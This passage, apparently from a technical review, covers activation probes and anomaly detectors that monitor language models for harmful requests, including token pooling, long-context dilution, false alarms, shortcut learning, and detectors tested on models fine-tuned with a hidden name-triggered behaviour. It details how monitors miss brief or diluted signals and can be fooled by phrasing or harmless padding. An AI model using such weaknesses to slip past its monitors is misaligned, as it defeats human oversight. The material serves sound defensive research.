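Attention probes and probes that average over all tokens did best, with little difference between them. Simple averaging did best on the smallest training sets. The attention probe reached a mean AUC of 0.916 across the six collections, while Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to judge each conversation, reached 0.929. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored slightly higher than the prompted model, 0.887 against 0.877. The paper's other comparison gives higher figures for what appear to be the same prompted models, 0.970 for the 70B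 model and 0.916 for the 8B model, so the probes may compare less well with prompting than in the first comparison.

The gap is also wider when the monitor must raise few false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. But the two kinds of monitor made different mistakes, so they work well together. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on all of them.

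Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the collection under test noticeably improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed every prompted model. This gives operators a strong reason to label some real traffic instead of relying only on generated texts.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

A probe that can stop a harmful answer partway through must make a prediction at every token, but people and other models usually label whole conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this mismatch when it trained a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each exchange between a user and the model in the training data had one harmfulness label.

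The simplest rule gives every token the label of its whole answer, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening, but only one later becomes harmful. The rule labels the opening 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. Later tokens can't change the opening's activations, so they are the same in both exchanges, and the probe can do no better than output 50% for harmless text.

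Cunningham and colleagues instead let the tokens count unequally towards the penalty:

*weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens*

This is the *softmax* formula. (The full version divides each score by a setting called the temperature, which was 1 in their training.) Suppose an exchange has four tokens with scores of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The last token gets 98% of the weight, and the other three share 2%. The penalties then work out as follows:

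| Label of the exchange | All tokens count equally | Softmax-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weighting penalizes low scores on the opening, while softmax weighting hardly does, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty for the single high score is almost four times as large under softmax weighting. This suits the monitor, since one false alarm would cut off the rest of a good answer. The weights always add up to one, so the probe is still penalized if it scores every token of a harmful exchange low.

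The second change was to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before computing the penalty. One token with a score of 8 among fifteen with scores of −2 gives an average of about −1.4, which is well within the harmless range. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window. It gives recent tokens more weight and requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

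Smoothing also hides real but brief signals. In the invented trace for "Tidy the old folder, delete the backups and report", the probability rose to 0.92 at "backups". Averaging the scores behind all ten probabilities lowers the result to 0.12. Instructions for making a weapon usually span many tokens, so smoothing probably loses little there. A window of 16 would be a poor choice for a deletion request that depends on one word.

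To find out what each change contributed, the team trained probes without one or both of them and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each change by itself reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results, as did two other penalty formulas designed for unfinished answers.

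The choice of layers also mattered, and more attacks succeeded when a probe read fewer of them. The best probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with all the lists joined into one, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It did better than the smaller of the two separate language-model classifiers tested and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

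The 1.4% rate calls for some caution because the attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody could change tactics in response to this probe. An attack also counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the rate look too low.

They also found that saving activations from every layer and loading them for training took far longer than recomputing them, so they used replay and trained several probes at once on the fresh activations.

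### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. For Llama 3.1 8B that comes to 8,192 operations per token for one layer, or 262,144 for all 32. The model itself takes about 16 billion operations per token, or two for each parameter.

McKenzie and colleagues use a count of this kind to claim that probes reduce computation by six orders of magnitude, a factor of about a million. They put their attention probe at 16,384 operations per token and a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters at about 16 billion. But an attention probe has two sets of 8,192 weights, or 16,384 in total. Counting two operations per weight, as they do for the larger monitors, gives 32,768 operations per token, which is about half a million times fewer than the monitor uses.

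In a similar estimate for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues put an all-layer probe at about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Their probe figure assumes 46 layers of 4,096 activations, but McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe takes about 667,000 operations, and the separate model takes about 12,000 times as many.

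Neither correction changes the conclusion that a probe's arithmetic takes very little compute. Both estimates leave out the overhead of obtaining the activations, which is reasonable only if the probe runs on the GPU, so that the server doesn't have to copy them out. The probe also loses its compute advantage when an operator can't access the monitored model's activations, such as when another company hosts the model, because the operator would have to run the text through a second model to get any.

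### Combining several detected elements

A single probe for "phishing" or "racism" has to learn a broad category from examples, and may flag harmless conversations on the same subject. GAVEL, the system that Rozenfeld and colleagues built, detects smaller elements and combines them with written rules. It has 23 elements, including creating content, making a threat, discussing taxation and telling someone to click on something. The rule for a fake tax authority is short:

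*threat AND taxation*

A threat about something else doesn't trigger this rule, and neither does a polite question about tax. The phishing rule requires content creation and any one of three other elements: telling someone to click or enter something, telling them to provide something, or discussing personal information. Each rule describes a structured pattern, since its elements can appear at different tokens. In the published tests, the elements could appear anywhere in the conversation.

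To train the detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts for each element. They then asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element by name, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave clearer signals than just feeding in the texts. They used the attention outputs of several layers, which worked better than the feed-forward outputs, and did not use the residual stream. The detector is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, and it gives a separate probability for each element. On Mistral 7B, another small open model, the detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that each token already took.

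The tests covered nine kinds of misuse. A classifier trained directly on the activations of each category wrongly flagged 7% of closely related harmless conversations on average, and 35% in the phishing test. GAVEL's average was close to zero, and it caught misuse slightly better overall. It also worked almost as well in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training texts were in English. This is good evidence that the detector had learned more than particular English words.

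GPT-4.1 also wrote the test conversations, and real ones were harder. On 1,000 natural conversations from two public collections, GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% in one and 0.8% in the other. This may be partly because GAVEL applies a rule to the whole conversation, so two harmless elements in unrelated parts of a long exchange can complete a pattern by accident.

Rules are easier to inspect than weights, but someone still has to write them well. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda combines content creation with electoral politics, so it would also flag a student's essay about voting systems. An engineer can see this fault and correct the rule without retraining the detector, which isn't possible with a list of 4,096 weights.

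### When a probe learns the wrong thing

A probe can learn to rely on any difference between the two groups of training examples, even an accidental one, such as the word "backups" appearing mostly in the destructive examples. This is the main weakness of trained detectors, and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it because the test examples usually contain the same accidental difference.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *False Sense of Security* with probes for malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but often failed almost completely on other collections. The accuracy of one probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% and 41.7% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. Larger models didn't solve the problem. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on a different harmful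 set, recognised less than 1% of the same prompts.

The researchers then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the probe still flagged about 79% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased them, the probe flagged only 4%, so it had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. Individual words also caused errors. In a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

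These training sets made the shortcut unusually easy because the harmless half came from a general collection of instructions and the harmful half from a separate one, so the halves differed in style as well as harmfulness. McKenzie and colleagues matched their two groups more carefully, and in their tests a classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe. But their probe still gave a false alarm when someone mentioned collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and the alarm stopped when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

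A probe can fail in this way even when the activations contain the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.874 on one but only 0.706 and 0.606 on the others. Probes trained on the new data, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, reached at least 0.869 on all three. The first probe had relied on directions among those 100 that transferred poorly.

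Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring texts along each direction and judge which directions described something general. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions raised the 0.706 result to 0.881, but the 0.606 result only to 0.662. They tested only one model and one training set, so the repair is promising but far from dependable.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the input instead. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then removed it so that it couldn't affect the answer. They tested only on collections left out of training. The instruction raised the average AUC by 0.038 on Llama and 0.032 on Gemma, but by less than 0.01 on Qwen, where the probe was already near its ceiling. Asking the model to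 sort messages into classes called A and B worked about as well, so they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

The check most developers can adopt immediately is to leave whole collections of examples out of training and use them for testing. For the deletion probe, this means testing on requests from a source that supplied none of the training examples. The harmless examples should also include sentences such as "Never delete the backups" and "Delete the second verse of my poem", so that the probe doesn't give a high score just because a request contains "delete" or "backups". Developers can also train a control probe on meaningless labels to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to fit its examples.

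## Turning token-by-token scores into one alarm

A probe produces a score for every token, but an operator usually needs one decision about a whole prompt or answer. *Pooling* is the rule that combines the token scores into a single value, which the monitor then compares with a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, taking the maximum score raises an alarm on the invented request to delete the backups, but taking the average of the same probe's scores doesn't.

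### Five pooling rules

In these formulas, s(t) is the probe's score at token t, and the text has n tokens.

The *mean* counts every token equally:

*(s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)) / n*

The *exponential moving average* updates a running value m at each token, starting from m(0) = 0:

*m(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × m(t − 1)*

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the newest token counts. With α = 0.5, the newest token's score has a weight of one half in the running value m, the previous token's score has a weight of one quarter, and so on. The pooled score is the highest value that m reaches in the text.

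The *maximum* is simply the largest single score:

*max of s(1), s(2), …, s(n)*

The *attention-weighted mean* uses the relevance r(t) that an attention probe computes for each token:

*(e^r(1) × s(1) + … + e^r(n) × s(n)) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(n))*

The *maximum of rolling means* averages every run of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

*max over all t of (s(t − w + 1) + … + s(t)) / w*

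McKenzie and colleagues introduced this last rule for probes, with a window of 40 tokens.

A server can update all five as each token arrives, so none of them requires it to keep old activations. The rolling rule needs the last w scores and the highest average so far, and the others need only one or two numbers. This is less obvious for attention, where every new token changes the share of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues give a shortcut that needs only the current average and the total weight so far:

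*new average = old average + share of the new token × (its score − old average)*

The share is the new token's e^r divided by the total weight, including its own.

### How averaging hides a brief signal

Suppose the score rises to 8 at one token and is zero everywhere else. The pooled score then depends almost entirely on how many neighbours the rule averages in:

| Pooling rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
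| Maximum | 8 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 10 tokens | 0.8 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 16 tokens | 0.5 |
| Mean of a 1,000-token text | 0.008 |

Averaging raw scores rather than probabilities also makes it easier for one token to trigger the alarm. A raw score has no upper limit, so one extreme token can push a moving average over any threshold. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a single token can raise the average to at most 0.5 when the background is zero and α is 0.5, and crossing a higher threshold takes at least two high tokens.

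Longer signals can disappear too if the text is long enough. Take a prompt of a million tokens in which the background score is −1 and a passage of 200 tokens scores 5. The mean is

*(999,800 × −1 + 200 × 5) / 1,000,000 = −0.9988*

A harmless prompt with the same background has a mean of −1. No threshold could reliably separate the two, because the means of ordinary prompts differ by much more than 0.0012. The mean would rise above zero only if the passage filled more than a sixth of the prompt, or about 167,000 tokens. A ten-token rolling maximum gives 5, since at least one window lies entirely inside the passage. A moving average with α = 0.5 also gets very close to 5 within ten tokens.

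An attention-weighted mean should handle this better because it can give the passage more weight, but the weights have a fixed total, so the passage's share shrinks as the rest of the prompt grows. Suppose the passage's tokens have a relevance of 2 and all the others have 0, so each token in the passage counts about 7.4 times as much as one outside it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the passage gets 65% of the weight and the pooled score is 2.9. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same passage gets 0.15% and the pooled score is −0.99. The passage's tokens would need a relevance of about 8.5 to get half the weight in the longer prompt. Training a probe only on short prompts doesn't push it to learn such a large gap.

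Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared pooling rules for a probe that detects requests for help with biological weapons. They trained the probe on averaged activations from about 70,000 prompts. At test time, one version kept the mean and another used a moving average of the token probabilities with α = 0.5. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate language model they tested, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. With the moving average, it did better than a separate model that uses about 2%. Both versions were trained the same way, so this is good evidence that pooling made the difference. However, the attackers who wrote some of the test prompts were trying to get past other classifiers, and might have found ways around this probe if they had targeted it.

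### How the maximum accumulates false alarms

The maximum never dilutes a signal, but one wrong score anywhere in the text is enough to raise an alarm. If each token has a chance p of a false alarm, and the tokens are independent, then

*chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Suppose p, the false alarm rate per token, is 1 in 100,000. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of setting off the monitor, which may be acceptable. At 100,000 tokens the chance is 63%, and at a million it is 99.995%. To keep the chance at 1% for a million-token prompt, the operator would need to lower p to about 1 in 100 million.

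False alarms at different tokens aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a false alarm at one makes a false alarm at the next more likely. With p at 1 in 100,000, a million-token prompt contains ten false alarms on average. If they come in bursts of 20, the average prompt contains half a burst, and the chance that a prompt contains any false alarms falls to about 39%. False alarms can also depend on the subject. If 1% of prompts were about computer security and all the false alarms occurred in those, each could contain a thousand false alarms and the other prompts none.

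Dependence of this kind therefore usually makes the maximum less likely to cause a false alarm than the formula suggests. However the tokens depend on one another, the chance of a false alarm can never exceed n × p, which is 1% for a million tokens at a per-token rate of 1 in 100 million. That rate is therefore safe, but it may be much stricter than necessary. A better approach is to run the monitor on whole harmless prompts of realistic length and measure how high their pooled scores go.

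A very strict threshold makes the maximum miss weaker signals. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that tokens are independent. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million then requires a threshold of 5.6 for single tokens. Averages of ten tokens vary much less, so they need a threshold of only 1.8 for the same rate. The maximum would catch the one-token rise to 8, but the ten-token average would miss it because averaging reduces it to 0.8. If ten tokens in a row score around 3, their average easily exceeds 1.8, but the chance that any of them reaches 5.6 is about 4%. Real probe scores have more extreme values than a bell curve, which strengthens the case for some averaging.

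A single word often causes such extreme scores, as when the word "emergency," describing an exit, set off the high-stakes probe. The probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a moving average with α = 0.1, so an isolated keyword adds only a tenth of its score to the average.

Averaging doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating, though. A monitor that halts an answer the first time its running score crosses the threshold is in effect using the maximum of that score over the whole answer, even if the score is an average. Longer answers therefore give it more chances to raise a false alarm. This also applies to the smoothed all-layer probe of Cunningham and colleagues.

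### Short training prompts, million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues studied both problems using prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on one layer in the middle of the model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short single prompts, and the team also chose the thresholds on short prompts.

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made the harmless ones by adding whole software repositories with related content before or after ordinary coding requests. For the attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the test because the training data contained the same underlying requests.

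Besides the mean and the moving average, they tested designs with several *heads*. In these designs, a small neural network first transforms each token's activations. Each head then scores the tokens using its own weights, and the probe adds the heads' results together. One design, MultiMax, takes each head's highest token score. Another, which they selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted mean inside each ten-token window and keeps the highest result.

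| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected rolling probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention pooling | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
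| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |

On short attacks, the best and worst of these probes differ by only about five percentage points. On long ones, the mean linear probe missed 99.13% and the attention probe 87.88%, while the selected rolling probe missed 3.03%. As dilution would predict, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' results therefore contradict their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long contexts.

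The two MultiMax probes caught every long attack but flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. Tests on short prompts gave little warning of this, since the 20-head version flagged 1.12% of harmless short prompts and the selected probe flagged 0.7%. If each long prompt behaved like 100 independent short ones, the selected probe would have flagged about 50% of harmless long prompts. It flagged only 1.23%, so either its false alarms are strongly clustered or repository code rarely triggers it.

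The threshold causes some of the false alarms. When the team gave missed attacks less weight in setting it, the MultiMax probes flagged 3.82% and 23.40% of harmless long prompts and still missed very few long attacks. With the same weighting, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts, while the mean linear probe missed 100% of long attacks. An operator can reduce accumulated false alarms by raising the threshold, which means missing some more attacks, but can't recover a signal that averaging has erased.

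The selected probe's window protects it from dilution because each window divides its attention weight among only ten tokens, however long the prompt is. Attention inside the window also preserves signals that a plain average would flatten. If one token scores 8 with a relevance of 4, and the other nine have scores and relevances of zero, the attention-weighted result is 6.9, compared with 0.8 for a plain average. But one wrongly scored token with high relevance can also dominate its window, so the design protects less against isolated errors than plain averaging does.

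The team also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the search generated about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at taking maxima. The final design, which uses both the highest and the lowest value across the tokens, missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. I give this result less weight because the search used feedback from some long prompts, whereas the rolling probe was trained and its threshold set on short ones.

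The differences between the best designs are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They estimate that repeating this procedure would reverse the order of the top designs about half the time. The evidence that the selected probe beats the mean and the ordinary attention probe is much stronger. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well any of the designs would stop an answer partway through.

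### Training on long prompts instead

A developer can also keep the ordinary attention probe and train it on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the share of long attacks the probe missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, and it flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. With this training, the probe could evidently learn to pick out a short passage among a million tokens. Its overall error, a weighted average across all the tests, was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected rolling probe's 2.64%.

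Training cost 22 times as much. The activations for the full training set didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software had to keep moving them in and out during training. The team wrote a custom loading system that increased chip utilization about fivefold.

The extra cost applies only to training, not to running the finished probe. An operator who trains one probe and uses it for months may accept 22 times the cost of a small training job. That cost is a much bigger obstacle for a team that trains 100 copies of each design or searches thousands of designs. The rolling probe gets nearly the same result from short prompts, so it is the more practical starting point. Testing still requires a modest set of long prompts, because short prompts would not have revealed any of the failures in the table.

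### When the evidence is spread across the text

A rule that scores a conversation by its worst passage works poorly when no single passage is decisive. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues on high-stakes conversations, probes based on a maximum did worse than the attention and averaging probes. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. On one collection of medical dialogues, the maximum-based probes did almost as well as the others, possibly because specific words there revealed the stakes.

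Their attention probe also showed the opposite weakness. Its score fell when they put a harmless request, for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, before a request for instructions on harassing people in the street. That prompt is only a sentence long, so a probe can lose a signal among harmless words well before a prompt reaches a million tokens.

Another option is to read only the last token and rely on the model's attention to have gathered the evidence there. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952 across 20 subject areas, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens. No text in that study was longer than 512 tokens, so the model had little to condense into the last token.

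The last token's score is less reliable when someone is trying to hide a request. *Before the Last Token* (2026) finds that in attacks a final-token probe missed, the score often rose earlier in the prompt, then collapsed by the end. Taking the maximum score over all positions was too noisy to solve the problem. The paper instead fits one statistical model to the activation sequences of harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts, then checks which model gives a new sequence the higher probability. This method caught 236 of the 250 attacks that the final-token probe had missed on Llama. Because the count covers only those missed attacks, it doesn't show how well the method would work alone.

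Research on false statements in long answers favours the maximum, perhaps because one invented fact is enough to make an answer wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum gave the best average AUC in all six tests. On Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

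### Choosing a window

The best guide to window length is the length of the shortest event the monitor must catch. In a simple model, an event lasts 20 tokens and raises the score by 2, while each token has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over w tokens divides the noise by the square root of w. The event keeps its full height in windows of up to 20 tokens, but longer windows dilute it.

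| Window | Height of the event | Noise | Height divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 tokens | 2 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 80 tokens | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 320 tokens | 0.125 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The event stands out most when the window matches its length. A window four times too short does as badly as one four times too long. But in real score traces, noise at neighbouring tokens is usually similar, so averaging removes less of it. A short window therefore loses less than the table suggests and a long window loses more, so an operator who is unsure of the event's length should choose the shorter window.

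Statisticians have studied the same problem in other fields, including satellite navigation, where a receiver must notice a brief fault quickly. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) notes that a threshold on single measurements is best for a change that lasts one measurement, and a running total of all past evidence is best for a change that never ends. For changes of intermediate length, it proposes a window as long as the change. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, prove a related result for monitors that must raise the alarm within a fixed number of measurements. The best rule uses only a recent window of that length, which becomes a threshold on single values if the monitor must react to the first measurement. These results require knowing how likely each measurement is with and without the change. A probe's score is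 only a rough substitute for that, so the results support the general approach but not a particular window length in tokens.

To choose a window, the operator can count the neighbouring tokens with high scores in the shortest real examples of the event. This count can differ a lot from the length of the text that a person would mark. In the request to delete the backups, a person might mark three words, but the score rises at only one token. A deletion monitor therefore needs a window of one or two tokens, or a moving average with a high α. It also needs a probe accurate enough to keep false alarms down.

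The window also affects how quickly the monitor can stop an answer. If background tokens score −1, tokens in a harmful passage score 5, and the threshold is 4, the maximum raises the alarm at the first token of the passage, a moving average with α = 0.5 at the third, a ten-token mean at the ninth, and a moving average with α = 0.1 at the eighteenth. If the server sends each token immediately, these delays determine how much harmful text reaches the user.

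Some events vary too much in length for one window. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that a moving window seems sensitive to a mismatch between its length and the signal's duration. The operator can run two windows on the same score trace, such as 2 tokens with a high threshold and 40 tokens with a lower one, and raise an alarm if either crosses its threshold. This adds almost no computation because the probe has already computed the scores. If false alarms are limited to 1% of harmless prompts, allowing each window 0.5% keeps the total within that limit.

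Averaging several times in a row is more likely to miss brief events. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for catching harmful answers as the model writes them, averages each layer's scores over 8 tokens after trimming extreme values, then averages across layers, then applies a moving average. This suits answers that drift towards harm over many tokens, but the trimming alone could remove a one-token rise. The method also resets its moving average to zero if a second check finds that an alarm was false. Otherwise, the old high scores would stay in the average and could set off the alarm again at the next token.

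## Watching for patterns nobody has defined

A trained probe can find only faults that someone has thought of and collected examples of, but an anomaly detector needs no such examples. The developer records the activations from several thousand ordinary requests, called the *reference set*, and fits a simple model to them. Each new request then gets a score for how far its activations lie from that model. To choose a threshold, the developer scores ordinary requests that weren't used to fit the model and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed.

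### Measuring distance from the usual

Some activations vary widely in ordinary use and others hardly move, so the same shift can be routine in one and remarkable in another. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this. If the activations vary independently, it is

*distance = √( (x₁ − m₁)² / v₁ + (x₂ − m₂)² / v₂ + … )*

Here x is an activation's new value, m is its average in the reference set, and v is its variance there. Suppose activations A and B have variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A shift of 2 in A counts as 2/2 = 1, while the same shift in B counts as 2/0.5 = 4. If both shift by 2, the distance is √(1 + 16), or about 4.1.

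The full version also accounts for correlations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by 1, the distance is 1.0. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the distance is 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

With 4,096 activations, the full version requires about 8.4 million variances and covariances. If the reference set has fewer examples than activations, it has no variation in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Developers avoid this by ignoring correlations or by keeping only the directions in which the reference set varies most. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores correlations. It measures how the activations at the last prompt token change from each layer to the next. It finds the clearest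 anomalies in dimensions that barely vary on clean prompts, so keeping only the directions of greatest variation could discard the signal.

A long list of activations also makes a small anomaly harder to detect. In an ordinary request, each activation adds about 1 to the squared distance, for a total of about 4,096. If the activations are independent and follow bell curves, this total varies by about 90 between requests. The shift of 2 in activation B adds only 16, which is far too little to notice.

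One remedy is to measure distance using fewer, better-chosen features. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) convert the activations into sparse autoencoder features and sort safe requests into clusters. They then measure a new request's distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only 1% to 2% of the features. Across six models, the simpler of their two detectors had an AUC between 0.762 and 0.937, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.756 and 0.914. The Mahalanobis distance did better on Gemma 4 26B, with 0.901 against 0.856. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached at least 0.972 on every model, so examples of the harm improved detection much more than a better distance measure did.

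### Neighbours, reconstruction and density

A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the reference activations and measures how far a new list of activations is from the closest few stored lists. It suits ordinary activity that falls into separate groups, such as code and poetry, because it doesn't measure distance from a single average that lies between them. It needs a reference set that contains something close to every ordinary request. A variant, the *local outlier factor*, compares the distance with the usual spacing in that neighbourhood. A gap of 0.5 gives a factor of roughly 5 where neighbours are 0.1 apart, but only 0.5 where they are 1 apart. Searching a million stored lists takes far more computation than running a probe, and rounding can change which neighbour is nearest.

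*Reconstruction error* is the difference between a list and the version a network rebuilds after compressing it into fewer numbers. The developer trains the network on ordinary requests and expects it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For activations A and B above, the simplest compressor would keep A and fill in B's average. A shift of 2 in B then gives an error of 2, while a shift in A gives no error. The method relies on a fault changing something the compressor discards. A very flexible compressor may rebuild faulty activity just as well as ordinary activity.

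A *density model* estimates how probable a list of activations is under the reference distribution and gives improbable lists high scores. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with a single bell-shaped cloud. Other models combine several clouds or use a *normalizing flow*, a network that transforms the activations into numbers with a simple, known distribution. These methods all depend on the fitted distribution being accurate far from the centre, where the reference set has the fewest examples.

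Instead of a distance, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses the angle between a prompt's last-token activations and the main direction in which safe prompts vary. This assumes that harmful prompts change the direction of the activation vector more reliably than its length.

### Testing detectors on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many of these methods on models with a known second behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from a "Bob" group. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and judging the sentiment of a text. The detectors learned only from Alice prompts and then had to pick out the Bob ones.

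An earlier version of this test had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any prompt without "Alice". Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in each group. Their reference set contained four Alice names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test used 12 other names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. The extra names made detection worse or no better on every task they compared except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock).

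Besides residual stream activations, they tried *attribution*, which estimates how much the final choice between "yes" and "no" would change if something replaced the output of each attention head. They also trained a probe to predict the model's answers and estimated how much similar replacements would disturb it. The main results, averaged over tasks, were:

| Features and scoring rule | AUC, Mistral 7B | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B |
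|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe disturbance, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

On Llama, counting sparse autoencoder features that had never been active in the reference set scored 0.737, and the probability from a normalizing flow scored 0.581. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much Mistral's answer changed scored 0.506, which is no better than guessing.

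The differences between tasks were much larger. These figures average all the detectors that learned only from the reference set:

| Task | AUC, Mistral 7B | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
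| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Some of the low scores don't count against the detectors. Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was no second behaviour to find. The science test was also unbalanced: the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But Llama had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than chance.

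A high score can also be misleading. The detectors averaged 0.878 on modular addition, even though Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for that task. They must have been responding to something other than a change in how the model worked out its answers, most likely the names. This casts some doubt on the other high scores, because a detector that recognises a group of names would do well on any of these tasks.

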